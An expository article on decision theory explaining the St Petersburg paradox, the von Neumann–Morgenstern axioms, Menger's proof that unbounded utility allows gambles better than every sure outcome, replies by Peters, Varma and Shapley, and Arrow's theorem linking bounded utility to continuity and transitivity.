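# Menger's and Arrow's results on unbounded utility: why it conflicts with continuity and transitivity

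## Gambles, expected utility and the axioms behind it

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. It assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, and says that a rational agent ranks risky options by the probability-weighted average of these numbers. An agent has unbounded utility if, for any good outcome and any chance however small, there is another outcome so good that the small chance of it is better than getting the good outcome for certain. The Austrian mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that such an agent faces gambles it values above every sure amount. The American economist Kenneth Arrow later turned the point into a theorem about preferences. Their results show that unbounded utility conflicts with axioms that most decision theorists accept, including continuity and transitivity. Bounded utility, which has upper and lower limits,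 avoids this conflict.

### The St Petersburg game

On 9 September 1713, the Swiss mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli described a game with a die in a letter to Pierre Rémond de Montmort, a French writer on games of chance (English translation in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*, 2013). A player throws until a six comes up and wins one coin if that happens on the first throw, two on the second and four on the third, with the prize doubling on each further throw. Montmort answered that the problem had no difficulty but did not work it out, and Nicolas did so himself. If the game is worth x, a player who misses on the first throw faces the same game with every prize doubled, worth 2x, so x = 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 2x. The only solution is x = −1/4, which is absurd because the player can never lose money. The algebra fails because the game's expected value is an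 infinite series with no finite sum.

In 1728 Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin. Modern accounts use his version with every prize doubled. The player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and collects 2 coins if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The chance that the first head comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is 2ⁿ, so each possible length of the game adds 1 to the expected payout. The expected payout is therefore 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Yet the player wins only 2 coins half the time, and no more than 4 three times in four. Cramer and Nicolas agreed that nobody of good sense would pay even 20 coins to play.

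The game is named after the St Petersburg academy, whose journal published an answer by Nicolas's cousin Daniel in 1738. Daniel Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (the title and date are those of the English translation), argued that people should average the utility of money rather than its quantity. A very poor man with a ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing might sensibly sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. Bernoulli supposed that a small gain dx adds utility in proportion to dx and in inverse proportion to the person's current wealth x. In symbols, dy = b dx/x for some constant b, and adding up these small steps gives a logarithm. Going from 100 ducats to 200 then adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

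The sum for prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on is short if the player has no other wealth. The utility of 2ⁿ coins is log 2ⁿ, which equals n log 2, so the expected utility of the game is

log 2 × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …).

If S is the sum in brackets, then S/2 is 1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + …, and subtracting this from S term by term leaves 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. So S/2 = 1 and S = 2. The expected utility is therefore 2 log 2, or log 4, which is the utility of 4 coins. This makes 4 coins the game's certainty equivalent, the sure outcome that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. Bernoulli's prizes were half as large, and he calculated a certainty equivalent of two ducats. For a player who already owned a thousand ducats, he put it at about six.

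Cramer had a similar idea ten years earlier, with two other functions in place of the logarithm. In one, any sum above 2²⁴ coins (about 17 million) is worth no more to the player than 2²⁴ coins. In the other, utility is the square root of the money. The table compares these rules for a player with no other wealth in the game that pays 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

| Utility of w coins | Certainty equivalent of the game | Ceiling on utility? |
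|---|---|---|
| w | none, since the game beats every sure sum | no |
| w up to 2²⁴, flat from there on | 13 | yes |
| square root of w | about 2.9 | no |
| log w | 2 | no |

Square-root and logarithmic utility are unbounded, yet under either one the St. Petersburg game is worth only a modest sum. This holds only because the game's prizes grow slowly enough. In Menger's modified game, the prizes grow fast enough to make expected utility infinite.

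### Gambles, mixtures and four axioms

Bernoulli assumed that a sensible person averages utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), derived the averaging from simpler conditions on preferences between gambles. A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with probabilities that sum to one, and a finite gamble has finitely many outcomes. A sure outcome counts as a gamble with a single entry. The St Petersburg game is not a finite gamble, since the first head may come on any toss.

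A mixture of two gambles uses a chance device to pick which one to play. Li (2025) gives an example with three outcomes in *From Axioms to Algorithms*. One gamble gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the other gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the device picks the first gamble with probability 0.6, the first outcome has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.3 and 0.2 for the other two. An agent that cares only about outcomes and their probabilities sees no difference between this two-stage procedure and a single gamble with the same final probabilities.

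The wording of the four axioms varies slightly from book to book. The versions here are close to those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022).

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent finds one better or finds them equally good. Someone choosing between a week by the sea and a week in the mountains either has a favourite or would be just as happy with either.
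- Transitivity: if A is better than B, which is in turn better than C, A must also be better than C. Someone who likes tea more than coffee and coffee more than water likes tea more than water. The theorem also needs the same rule with "at least as good as" in place of "better than".
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. Someone who would rather win a bicycle than a radio would rather enter a raffle for the bicycle than one for the radio, if the odds and the consolation prize are the same.
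- Archimedean continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a small enough chance of A, with C otherwise, is worse than B, and a large enough chance is better than B. People cross a busy road for a better lunch although a car might kill them, and would stay put if death were nearly certain.

Each of these axioms can be disputed. Completeness is clearly an idealisation, and independence has drawn the most criticism, partly because people violate it in experiments. Continuity rules out any single outcome of infinite value. It requires that a small enough chance of a good outcome A be worse than B, so it fails if an agent thinks A so good that any chance of it, however small, beats B.

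### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

If an agent's preferences over finite gambles satisfy the four axioms, there is a utility function u that assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent finds one gamble at least as good as another exactly when the first has at least as high a probability-weighted average of u. Conversely, anyone who ranks finite gambles by such an average satisfies all four axioms.

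The proof shows how to measure u. It assigns utility 0 to a baseline outcome O and utility 1 to a better outcome G. For an outcome x between them, continuity (with help from the other axioms) guarantees exactly one probability p at which a chance p of G, with O otherwise, is just as good as x. The utility u(x) is then p. If x is better than G, the proof instead finds the chance p of x, with O otherwise, that is just as good as G, and u(x) is 1/p. For example, an outcome has utility 1,000 if a one-in-a-thousand chance of it, with O otherwise, is just as good as G. A similar comparison gives negative utilities to outcomes worse than O.

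Independence then implies that a gamble's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Suppose x is as good as a 60% chance of G and y is as good as a 30% chance, with O otherwise in both cases. In an even gamble between x and y, the agent can swap each outcome for its equivalent without making the gamble better or worse. The result is a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 45% chance of G, which matches the average utility of the original gamble. Every gamble whose outcomes lie between O and G reduces in this way to some chance of G, and a larger chance is better. When a gamble contains outcomes better than G or worse than O, the same argument works with its best and worst outcomes as the reference points, and a change of scale restores the old units. A finite gamble has a best and a worst outcome, but a gamble like the St Petersburg game, whose prizes keep improving for ever,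 has no best outcome, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

The choice of O and G was arbitrary, so the theorem fixes u only up to the choice of zero point and unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to temperature, where multiplying a Celsius reading by 9/5 and adding 32 gives the same temperature in Fahrenheit. Whether one outcome has twice the utility of another depends on where the zero is set, but comparisons of differences in utility come out the same on every scale.

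The expected utility formula is Bernoulli's, but its interpretation is now somewhat different, according to the HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, a page on the history of economics. Bernoulli began with the usefulness of money and concluded how people should gamble, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern began with choices between gambles and derived utilities from them. These utilities are not amounts of pleasure, and philosophers still disagree about whether they also measure something real, such as strength of desire, or merely summarise preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Arrow among those who took the second view.

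An agent can think pleasure is limitless and still have bounded utility. Suppose someone believes that every extra year of life holds as much happiness as the one before. This person would still refuse to give up a certain fifty more years for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a longer life, however long, with immediate death otherwise. If immediate death has utility zero, these refusals alone imply that no length of life has more than a thousand times the utility of fifty years.

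### Unbounded utility

The definition of unbounded utility also doesn't need quantities of good. Given a baseline outcome O, an agent's utility is unbounded if, for every outcome B better than O and every probability p above zero, there is an outcome A such that a gamble giving A with probability p and O otherwise is better than getting B for certain. (At least one outcome must be better than O, or the condition would hold trivially.) Utility is unbounded below if the mirror image holds: for every B worse than O and every such p, there is an outcome A bad enough that the same gamble is worse than getting B for certain.

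This corresponds to utility having no upper bound. If u(O) = 0, the gamble on A beats B exactly when p × u(A) is greater than u(B), that is, when u(A) is greater than u(B)/p. Some A always meets this condition if utility is unbounded, but if utility has an upper bound M, no A meets it when p is smaller than u(B)/M.

The definition is compatible with Archimedean continuity, although the two seem to conflict. Continuity means that for any given prize A, some chance of it is small enough to make the gamble worse than B, while unboundedness means that for any given chance, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better than B. For an agent whose utility is the number of euros it receives, a one-in-a-million chance of 20 million euros is worth 20 euros and beats a sure 10. A one-in-three-million chance of the same prize is worth less than 7 euros, so the agent prefers the sure 10. There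 is no largest prize, but for each prize some chance is small enough to make the gamble worse than the sure 10.

That agent ranks all finite gambles by their average payout and so satisfies all four axioms, yet its utility is unbounded. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for finite gambles therefore permits unbounded utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* wrongly says that the axioms entail a bounded utility function. Its argument shows that continuity rules out a prize of infinite utility, but utility can be finite for every prize and still have no upper bound, just as every whole number is finite and there is no largest one. Li's paper, which gives a computer-checked proof of the theorem, does not bear on the question because it assumes a finite set of outcomes, so utility must have a maximum. The theorem itself requires only that each gamble be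 finite, and the gambles can draw on an infinite set of outcomes.

Unbounded utility becomes a problem when gambles can have infinitely many possible outcomes, or when continuity is stronger than the Archimedean axiom, as in Arrow's theorem. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, treats finite gambles in one chapter and more general gambles in a later one, where bounded utilities enter. Preferences over finite gambles don't determine how an agent should rank infinite ones. That requires a further principle, and even a weak one causes difficulty. Suppose that cutting a gamble short after n tosses, and giving only the baseline outcome from then on, never makes it better. Then the whole gamble is at least as good as each of its shortened versions, and when utility is unbounded, the values of those versions can grow without limit.

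## Menger's construction: a gamble worth more than any sure amount

Menger's construction works for any agent whose utility has no upper bound. The baseline outcome O has utility 0. Some outcome x₁ has utility at least 2, some x₂ at least 4, some x₃ at least 8, and in general some xₙ at least 2ⁿ. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the agent gets xₙ if the first head comes on toss n. The agent therefore has a 1/2 chance of x₁, a 1/4 chance of x₂, a 1/8 chance of x₃, and so on. The outcomes can be sums of money, years of life or anything else the agent cares about.

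When the utilities are exactly 2, 4, 8 and so on, the result is the St Petersburg gamble with prizes in utility instead of coins. X denotes this gamble in the proofs. If no outcome has a utility of exactly 4 for the agent, the prize can instead be a gamble that gives a 4/5 chance of an outcome with utility 5 and O otherwise, because this finite gamble has utility 4.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers only finite gambles, so it does not justify ranking X by the infinite sum 1 + 1 + 1 + …. A sound proof compares X only with finite gambles.

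### The proof by truncation

Let Xₙ be X cut short after n tosses. The agent gets the usual prize if the first head comes by toss n, and O if it doesn't. This truncated gamble has finitely many outcomes, so its utility is the probability-weighted average

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + … + 1/2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = n.

Now take any sure outcome B, as good as you like. Its utility u(B) is some finite number.

1. Choose a whole number n greater than u(B). Xₙ has utility n, so Xₙ is better than B.
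2. X and Xₙ give the same prize if the first head comes by toss n. If it comes later, X gives one of the larger prizes and Xₙ gives only O. An option that does at least as well in every case, and better in some case with a positive probability, is better (this principle is called dominance). So X is better than Xₙ.
3. By transitivity, X is better than B.

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) give this argument using the example of a woman who values every extra dollar equally. The argument doesn't require summing an infinite series, and it applies to any agent with unbounded utility who ranks finite gambles by expected utility and accepts dominance and transitivity.

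B can be any outcome, including one of the prizes, so X is better than every prize it could yield. The agent therefore knows before the first toss that it will end up with something worse than the gamble itself. Russell and Isaacs quote a quip by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Harris Nover that "all the payoffs are below average".

### Logarithmic utility and a bounded alternative

Bernoulli's logarithm gives the original game a finite expected utility, but it does not do so for a game whose prizes grow much faster. Suppose the game pays e to the power 2ⁿ when the first head comes on toss n, where e is about 2.718. The first five prizes are about 7, 55, 2,981, 8.9 million and 79 trillion units. The natural logarithm of the nth prize is 2ⁿ, so an agent with logarithmic utility and no other wealth faces X again.

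Suppose the game stops after n tosses and pays 1 unit if no head has come up. That payment has utility 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The shortened game has utility n, so its certainty equivalent is eⁿ units. By contrast, if an agent's utility for w units is w/(w + 1000), it rises towards 1 as w grows but never reaches it.

| Tosses allowed | Certainty equivalent with log w | Certainty equivalent with w/(w + 1000) |
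|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 148 | 256 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 306 |
| 20 | 485 million | 308 |
| no limit | none, since the game beats every sure sum | 308 |

The first three prizes add about 0.004, 0.013 and 0.094 to the bounded agent's expected utility, the fourth adds 0.0625, and all the later ones together add another 0.0625. The total is about 0.235, which is the utility of 308 units. The fifth prize is nearly nine million times as large as the fourth, but both have utilities so close to the upper bound that the difference hardly matters. All the prizes after toss n can together add at most 1/2ⁿ.

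For short games the bounded agent is more willing to gamble than the logarithmic agent, and would give up 200 units to play the five-toss game when the logarithmic agent would not. The difference that matters here appears only when the prizes become enormous. No choice of prizes could make the bounded agent prefer a gamble to every sure sum. Each prize has a utility below 1, so the gamble's average utility is also below 1, and some sure sum has a higher utility than that average.

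The logarithmic agent would give up a sure trillion units to play the full game, even though the game pays less than 9 million fifteen times in sixteen. This is because even the version that stops after 28 tosses is worth about 1.4 trillion to the agent.

### What "infinite certainty equivalent" means

Economists sometimes say that a gamble like X has an infinite certainty equivalent. They mean that X is better than every sure outcome, not that the agent finds some infinite sum exactly as good as X. Strictly speaking, X has no certainty equivalent.

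Russell and Isaacs point out that an infinitely good outcome would be too good to fill the gap. Suppose the agent prefers some outcome, such as true love or an infinite amount of money, to every one of X's prizes. X is certain to yield one of those prizes, so an agent who gave up the outcome to play X would end up worse off however the coin landed. By dominance, the infinitely good outcome is better than X.

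This covers every case, provided that the agent can compare any two options. An outcome that is better than all the prizes is better than X. An outcome that isn't better than all of them is no better than some particular prize, and X beats that prize, so X is better than the outcome. No sure outcome is therefore exactly as good as X, and an agent that trades one for X gives up either too little or too much. Only something like a ticket for another St Petersburg gamble could be a fair exchange.

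Ordinary gaps can be filled. A ticket that pays one dollar if a die lands on six is worth a sixth of a dollar to someone who values dollars equally. No mint makes a coin of that value, but one could, and the coin would fit into the agent's ranking. By contrast, no new outcome could be worth exactly as much as X. Russell and Isaacs conclude that exotic number systems can't solve this problem either. A theory might allow infinite utilities of different sizes, but a sure outcome with the same utility as X would still have to be better or worse than X.

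### The mirror case

If utility has no floor, the same construction produces a gamble worse than every sure outcome. The gamble gives outcome yₙ, with utility −2ⁿ, if the first head comes on toss n, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. A shortened version that stops after n tosses, and gives O if no head has come up, has utility −n. The full gamble is worse than this version because it replaces O with something worse when the first head comes after toss n. For any sure outcome, some n makes the shortened gamble worse than that outcome, so the full gamble is worse too.

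Logarithmic utility has this problem as well, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Suppose someone with a million units must play a game that shrinks their fortune by a factor of e to the power 2ⁿ if the first head comes on toss n. Half the time they keep about 135,000 units. But an agent with logarithmic utility would rather be left with a single unit for certain, since even a version of the game that stops after 14 tosses has lower expected utility. To avoid such gambles, an agent needs a utility function that is bounded below as well as above. The function −1/w, for example, never rises above zero but has no lower bound, so it allows a gamble of this kind.

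### Menger's paper and its reception

Menger was the son of the economist Carl Menger. Menger (1979) recalled, in a note to a reprint of his essay *The role of uncertainty in economics*, that he had essentially completed the essay by 1923 and presented it to the Viennese Economic Society in 1927. According to *Ethics and economics in Karl Menger*, Hans Mayer, the editor of Vienna's economics journal, refused to print it because it had too many formulas. It came out in 1934, after Oskar Morgenstern took over as editor, and an English translation followed in 1967. According to the HET Website, Menger also encouraged von Neumann to look into axioms for expected utility.

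Menger thought Bernoulli's logarithm was an ad hoc choice, and he used a modified game to show that it didn't solve the general problem. In this game, a player with wealth W receives W × e^(2ⁿ) − W if the first head comes on toss n, which brings total wealth to W × e^(2ⁿ). The gain in logarithmic utility is 2ⁿ, so the expected gain is 1 + 1 + 1 + …. Menger argued that every unbounded utility function allows a game like this, and concluded that utility must be bounded.

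To reach that conclusion from the mathematics, he needed a reason to think that nobody should value a gamble so highly. He appealed to ordinary behaviour, writing that it was obvious that "no normal person would risk his total fortune or a substantial amount" in the modified game. *Ethics and economics in Karl Menger* reports that he also thought most people underrate very small and very large probabilities and overrate those in the middle, and that their attitude to risk depends on how much they have beyond what they need to maintain their standard of living.

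Whether a normal person would refuse the gamble is weak evidence of whether a rational person must. Russell and Isaacs distrust intuitions about huge prizes. They cite an experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than others would pay to save 2,000, which suggests that people barely register differences between large numbers. If so, people's reluctance to stake much on X may be a mistake. Neither the truncation proof nor Arrow's theorem depends on such intuitions.

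Economists received the paper warmly, judging by the verdicts that Peters (2011) collects in *Menger 1934 revisited*. Arrow restated the general recipe in 1951. Paul Samuelson wrote in 1977 that nothing earthshaking had happened in the subject between Bernoulli and Menger, and called the paper "a modern classic that stands above all criticism", though he teased Menger about the tone by listing all the places where Menger appealed to what sane or normal people do. Harry Markowitz accepted that utility had to be bounded. But in 1974 Terence Ryan complained that this requirement ruled out many of the most useful functions, including the logarithm, and Arrow acknowledged that the result met with "a good deal of resistance". Seidl (2012), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, again concluded, as Menger had, that only bounded utility functions avoid the paradox.

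### Peters's objection

The physicist Ole Peters thinks Menger's admirers all missed two errors. One is about the modified game. Its worst result, a head on the first toss, pays W × e² − W, or about 6.4 times the player's wealth. A player who spends their whole fortune on a ticket is therefore certain to come out far ahead. Menger said that no normal person would do this, but any sensible person would.

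The other alleged error concerns the ticket price. Menger showed that the expected utility of the payouts is infinite, and Arrow added in his summary that the player would therefore pay any finite amount to play. Peters replies that this ignores how paying affects a player with logarithmic utility. A player with wealth W who pays P and wins the smallest payout, D, ends up with W − P + D. As P approaches W + D, this amount approaches zero and its logarithm falls without limit, so the player will never pay W + D or more, however large the other prizes are. In Menger's game the limit is W × e², about 7.4 times the player's wealth. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, repeat the point and conclude that there is no good reason to ban unbounded utility functions.

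Bernoulli's own method gives a lower limit. He calculated the expected gain in utility as if the ticket were free, then subtracted the utility lost by paying for it. That loss grows without limit as the price approaches W. Peters applies this method to Menger's game with a maximum of n tosses and a refund if no head appears. The highest acceptable price is W × (1 − e⁻ⁿ), which is always less than W but approaches it as n grows. With ten tosses allowed, the player would pay more than 99.99% of their wealth.

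Unbounded utility remains a problem even though Peters is right about the example, and right that a player with logarithmic utility won't pay an unlimited price. The generous worst case is easy to remove by making the first results pay nothing. Suppose a player has 100,000 units and a ticket costs 99,999. The game pays nothing if a head appears in the first 20 tosses, which happens in all but about one in a million games. If the first head comes on a later toss n, the game pays e^(2ⁿ) units.

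Keeping the money gives the player a utility of log 100,000, or about 11.5. A player who buys the ticket and wins nothing has 1 unit left, with a utility of 0. From the 21st toss onwards, toss n has a probability of 1/2ⁿ of winning a prize whose logarithm is 2ⁿ, so it adds slightly more than 1 to expected utility. By toss 32 the total is more than 12, so the player will buy the ticket even if the game stops there, and will almost certainly be left with 1 unit.

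The same reasoning works for every price below total wealth. If the player has r units left after paying, the version of this game that stops after toss m has an expected utility of more than

(m − 20) + p × log r,

where p is the chance of winning nothing. When r is less than 1, the second term is negative, but it is never lower than log r, which is a fixed number. The first term grows without limit as m increases, so for some m the total is higher than the utility of keeping the money. The full game is better still. A logarithmic player will therefore pay any price that leaves something, however little, for a game that almost always pays nothing. This is the behaviour Menger thought no normal person would show, and it doesn't depend on a guaranteed profit.

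Moreover, players refuse to pay everything only if their utility function, like the logarithm, falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. The square root of w is unbounded above but equals 0 when w is 0. If the later prizes are 4ⁿ, with square roots of 2ⁿ, a player with this utility function will pay everything they have. Peters's argument about the price therefore does not defend unbounded utility in general.

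A simpler reply leaves out the ticket altogether. The finance professor Jayanth Varma, in *St. Petersburg, Menger and slippery infinities*, suggests asking what sure reward a person would forgo in order to play. Someone with logarithmic utility wouldn't pay a trillion dollars for Menger's game, but would choose the game over a gift of a trillion dollars. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, uses two equations from Samuelson to show the difference. If U is utility and Xᵢ is the payout when the first head comes on toss i, the highest acceptable price f satisfies

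U(W) = Σ 2⁻ⁱ U(W − f + Xᵢ),

and the sure gift f* that would be just as good as a free ticket satisfies

U(W + f*) = Σ 2⁻ⁱ U(W + Xᵢ).

The second equation subtracts nothing from the player's wealth, so the steep fall of the logarithm near zero doesn't affect it. The right-hand side is infinite, so no finite gift f* can match it. Varma says that Menger recognised the difference between the two amounts and never claimed that anyone would pay an infinite price. Arrow's remark about paying any finite amount is wrong for logarithmic utility, but Menger's theorem still holds because it is about the comparison with sure amounts.

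Peters has a further motive for defending the logarithm. In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, Peters (2010) argues that people should care about how fast their wealth grows over many rounds of play, and shows that this long-run growth rate equals the expected change in the logarithm of wealth. On this view the logarithm describes how wealth compounds, not how much anyone enjoys money. Varma objects that a single random number could replace the coin tosses, leaving no time to average over. This objection fails because Peters treats each round as instantaneous and averages over repeated rounds. The argument is more limited by its assumption that players can face equivalent games as often as they like. Peters accepts that real people would be unwise to follow it literally in Menger's game, which might come along once in a lifetime. It is therefore of little use for a single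 choice between X and a sure outcome.

### Could anyone pay the prizes?

The economist Lloyd Shapley (1972), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, objected, more practically, that no rational person would believe the prizes are real. Unless the gambler trusts a promise that nobody could keep, the game does not show that valuing every dollar equally is absurd. A bank with 2³⁰ coins, roughly a billion, could pay the original game's prizes in full only if the first head came by toss 30. If it handed over everything it had when the first head came later, the game's expected payout would be 31 coins. Kaneko (2022), in *A St.Petersburg Market*, agrees that a banker's finite budget is enough to remove the paradox in its original form. Menger's prizes grow far faster, and the sixth is already about 6 × 10²⁷ units.

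This is a good answer to anyone who uses the coin game to show that money must have diminishing utility, but it does less to defend unbounded utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version, which it credits to Paul Weirich following Menger, in which the prizes are amounts of utility and can take any form, so no bank has to hold them. If every good the agent cares about has a fixed limit, as Peters and Gell-Mann say of money, then utility may be bounded over all the outcomes that could really happen. But then the agent escapes Menger's result because its utility is bounded.

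Doubt about the promise blocks the construction only if it grows fast enough as the prizes get larger. Suppose the agent thinks that a promise of outcome x has a chance q(x) of coming true, with O otherwise. The promise is then worth q(x) × u(x). If these products have an upper limit, no game made of such promises can be worth more than that limit. If they don't, the recipe works as before, with promises worth at least 2, 4, 8 and so on as the prizes. Giving every promise the same one-in-a-billion chance doesn't block it, because the products still have no upper limit.

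Shapley (1976), in *Lotteries and Menus*, separated the two issues. He argued that a version of the coin game with bounded but unbelievably large utilities makes valuing every dollar equally look just as absurd as the original does. The logical challenge to unbounded utility arises just as well without a lottery, when people simply choose outcomes from a menu. His main example is a game called "Blank Check", in which someone who can write any sum on a cheque, and always wants more, has no best sum to write.

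## Arrow's theorem: why such a gamble breaks continuity or transitivity

Valuing X above every sure outcome may be strange, but it is not in itself inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the St Petersburg paradox is not strictly a paradox, because the story of the coin game contains no formal contradiction. Menger appealed to what normal people do to produce a conflict, but axioms can also produce one. A contradiction appears once the agent considers a small chance of X instead of X itself, because Archimedean continuity requires that some chance of X be too small to be worth a sure good.

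### The proof

O is still the baseline outcome, with utility 0, and G is a better outcome, with utility 1. X is the St Petersburg gamble, and Xₙ, the version that stops after n tosses, has utility n. The proof uses five premises: expected utility for finite gambles, dominance, transitivity, Archimedean continuity and availability. Availability, the only new premise, is that X and chances of X are on offer and that the other premises apply to them.

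The steps are as follows.

1. Take any probability p above zero and a whole number n greater than 1/p.
2. Compare a chance p of X with a chance p of Xₙ, with O otherwise in both cases. Let the same chance device and the same coin settle both. The results differ only if the device selects the coin game and the first head comes after toss n, which has probability p/2ⁿ. X then gives a prize and Xₙ gives O. By dominance, the chance of X is better than the chance of Xₙ.
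3. The chance of Xₙ is a finite gamble with utility p × n, which is more than 1, so it is better than G.
4. By transitivity, the chance p of X is better than G.
5. This holds for every p above zero, so any chance of X, however small, is better than G.
6. X is better than G (the case where p = 1), and G is better than O. Archimedean continuity therefore requires some chance of X, with O otherwise, to be worse than G. This contradicts step 5.

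For a one-in-a-thousand chance of X, n = 1001 is enough. A 1/1000 chance of X₁₀₀₁ has utility 1001/1000 = 1.001, slightly more than G, and the same chance of X is better still. The agent therefore gives up G for a gamble that leaves it with O 999 times in a thousand. If the chance is one in a million, the same argument works with a shortened game of 1,000,001 tosses. The proof also works for sure outcomes much better than G. For one with utility 50, any n greater than 50/p is enough.

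Continuity holds for every shortened game. A chance of X₁₀ is worse than G if it is below 1/10, and a chance of X₁₀₀₀ is worse than G if it is below 1/1000. But X is better than all the shortened games, so a chance of X that was worse than G would have to be below 1/n for every n, and no positive number is that small.

A forum post, *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes*, suggests a shorter route to the same conclusion. One version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from gambles instead of outcomes. If X is one of those gambles and the axioms hold, X has a utility, which must be a finite number. Suppose it is 5,000. X is better than X₅₀₀₁ by dominance, and X₅₀₀₁ has utility 5,001, so the utility of X must be higher than 5,000. The same argument rules out every other number.

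An agent with bounded utility has no such problem. If no outcome has a utility above 100, no gamble does either, so a chance below 1/100 of even the best gamble, with O otherwise, is worse than G. Unbounded utility conflicts with the premises, so an agent that satisfies all five must have a ceiling on its utility.

Utility must also be bounded below. Let Y be the mirror gamble, with outcomes of utility −2, −4, −8 and so on. A gamble that gives Y with probability p and G otherwise is worse than the same gamble with Y cut off after n tosses. The cut-off version has utility (1 − p) − pn, which is below 0, the utility of O, when n is greater than 1/p. So adding any risk of Y to G, however small, makes it worse than O. This violates continuity, which requires that a small enough risk leave G better than O.

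### Agents that reject one premise

The simplest way to give up expected utility for finite gambles is to ignore very small probabilities. Suppose an agent treats any outcome less likely than one in a million as impossible. In a 1/1000 chance of X, the prize for a first head on toss n has a probability of 1/(1000 × 2ⁿ), which is below the cut-off from the tenth toss on. The agent therefore counts only the first nine prizes, values the gamble at 9/1000 and prefers G. It also prefers G to a one-in-two-million chance of anything, so it no longer behaves as if its utility were unbounded. It violates dominance too, because it finds a 1/1000 chance of X no better than the same chance of X₉.

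*VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* shows that an agent that rejects only dominance can satisfy every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom. The axioms relate a gamble's value to the values of finitely many parts, but no finite mixture of sure prizes makes up X, so the prizes' utilities do not determine X's value. The post assigns X a value and extends it consistently to all other gambles using the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that allows infinitely many selections at once.

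For example, the prizes could have utilities 2, 4, 8 and so on while X has utility 3. A 1/1000 chance of X is then worth 0.003, less than G, as continuity requires. But the agent prefers X₄, with utility 4, to X, although X never gives a worse result. The first four prizes contribute 4 to the value of X, so the rest of the game must contribute −1. The probability of reaching the rest of the game, by tossing four tails in a row, is 1/16, so the agent values it at −16 once there. At that point the agent would rather have O than play on, even though the worst remaining prize has utility 32.

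Without transitivity, the agent can accept dominance and still prefer G to a small chance of X. It then prefers a 1/1000 chance of X to a 1/1000 chance of X₁₀₀₁, the chance of X₁₀₀₁ to G, and G to the chance of X. Each preference is reasonable alone. But if all three options are available, the agent has no best choice, because whichever one it picks, it prefers another.

An agent that rejects continuity accepts step 5 and prefers any chance of X to any sure outcome. If O is immediate death, it would give up a long and happy life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of X and almost certainly die. *Non-Archimedean Expected Utility* gives a formal theory of such preferences. It derives a lexicographic rule, under which the agent compares options by what matters most and considers anything less important only to break ties. Such an agent might rank gambles by their chance of some supreme good and compare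 ordinary utilities only when those chances are equal.

The remaining possibility is to exclude X from the theory. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn 1975) gives axioms under which every gamble that the agent ranks has a finite expected utility, although utility itself can be unbounded. Some gambles with infinitely many possible prizes qualify. If the prize for a first head on toss n has utility 1.5ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ, the prizes add 3/4, 9/16, 27/64 and so on to the expected utility, for a total of 3. X does not qualify, so the agent does not rank X against G.

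Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, also favours restricting the options. Wakker blames the requirement that an agent rank every conceivable option, and knows of no sensible complete ranking of options with infinite expected utility. However, an agent can't avoid the conflict just by declining to compare X with G. The proof doesn't assume the agent can compare every pair of infinite gambles, and if dominance and transitivity apply to X, they already commit the agent to preferring X to G. The restriction must therefore exclude X from the scope of the other premises as well.

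### Arrow's theorem for states of the world

Arrow (1951) surveyed work on uncertainty in economics, philosophy, mathematics and statistics in *Alternative Approaches to the Theory of Choice in Risk-Taking Situations*. His early treatment of the problem there took from Menger both the method of constructing the prizes and the reason for objecting to the result. In the passage that Peters quotes, Arrow wrote that economists reject the player's willingness to pay any finite amount as "contrary to intuition".

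Arrow returned to the theory of choice in lectures published in Helsinki in 1965. *Exposition of the theory of choice under uncertainty* (Arrow, 1966) is a revised version of the first lecture, and a book of essays followed in 1971. According to Wakker, the 1971 book derives bounded utility from axioms similar to those of the statistician Leonard Savage. This gave economists a reason to reject unbounded utility that did not depend on intuitions about the coin game. Arrow defended the conclusion against Ryan in 1974.

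In Arrow's framework, an option assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and an event is a set of states. For the coin game, a state can be the number of the toss on which the first head comes. An endless run of tails has probability zero, so we omit it. Arrow also used vanishing sequences of events, in which each event lies inside the one before and no state belongs to all of them. One such sequence is "the first head comes after toss 1", "after toss 2", "after toss 3" and so on. The state in which the first head comes on toss 40 belongs to the first 39 of these events and to none of the later ones.

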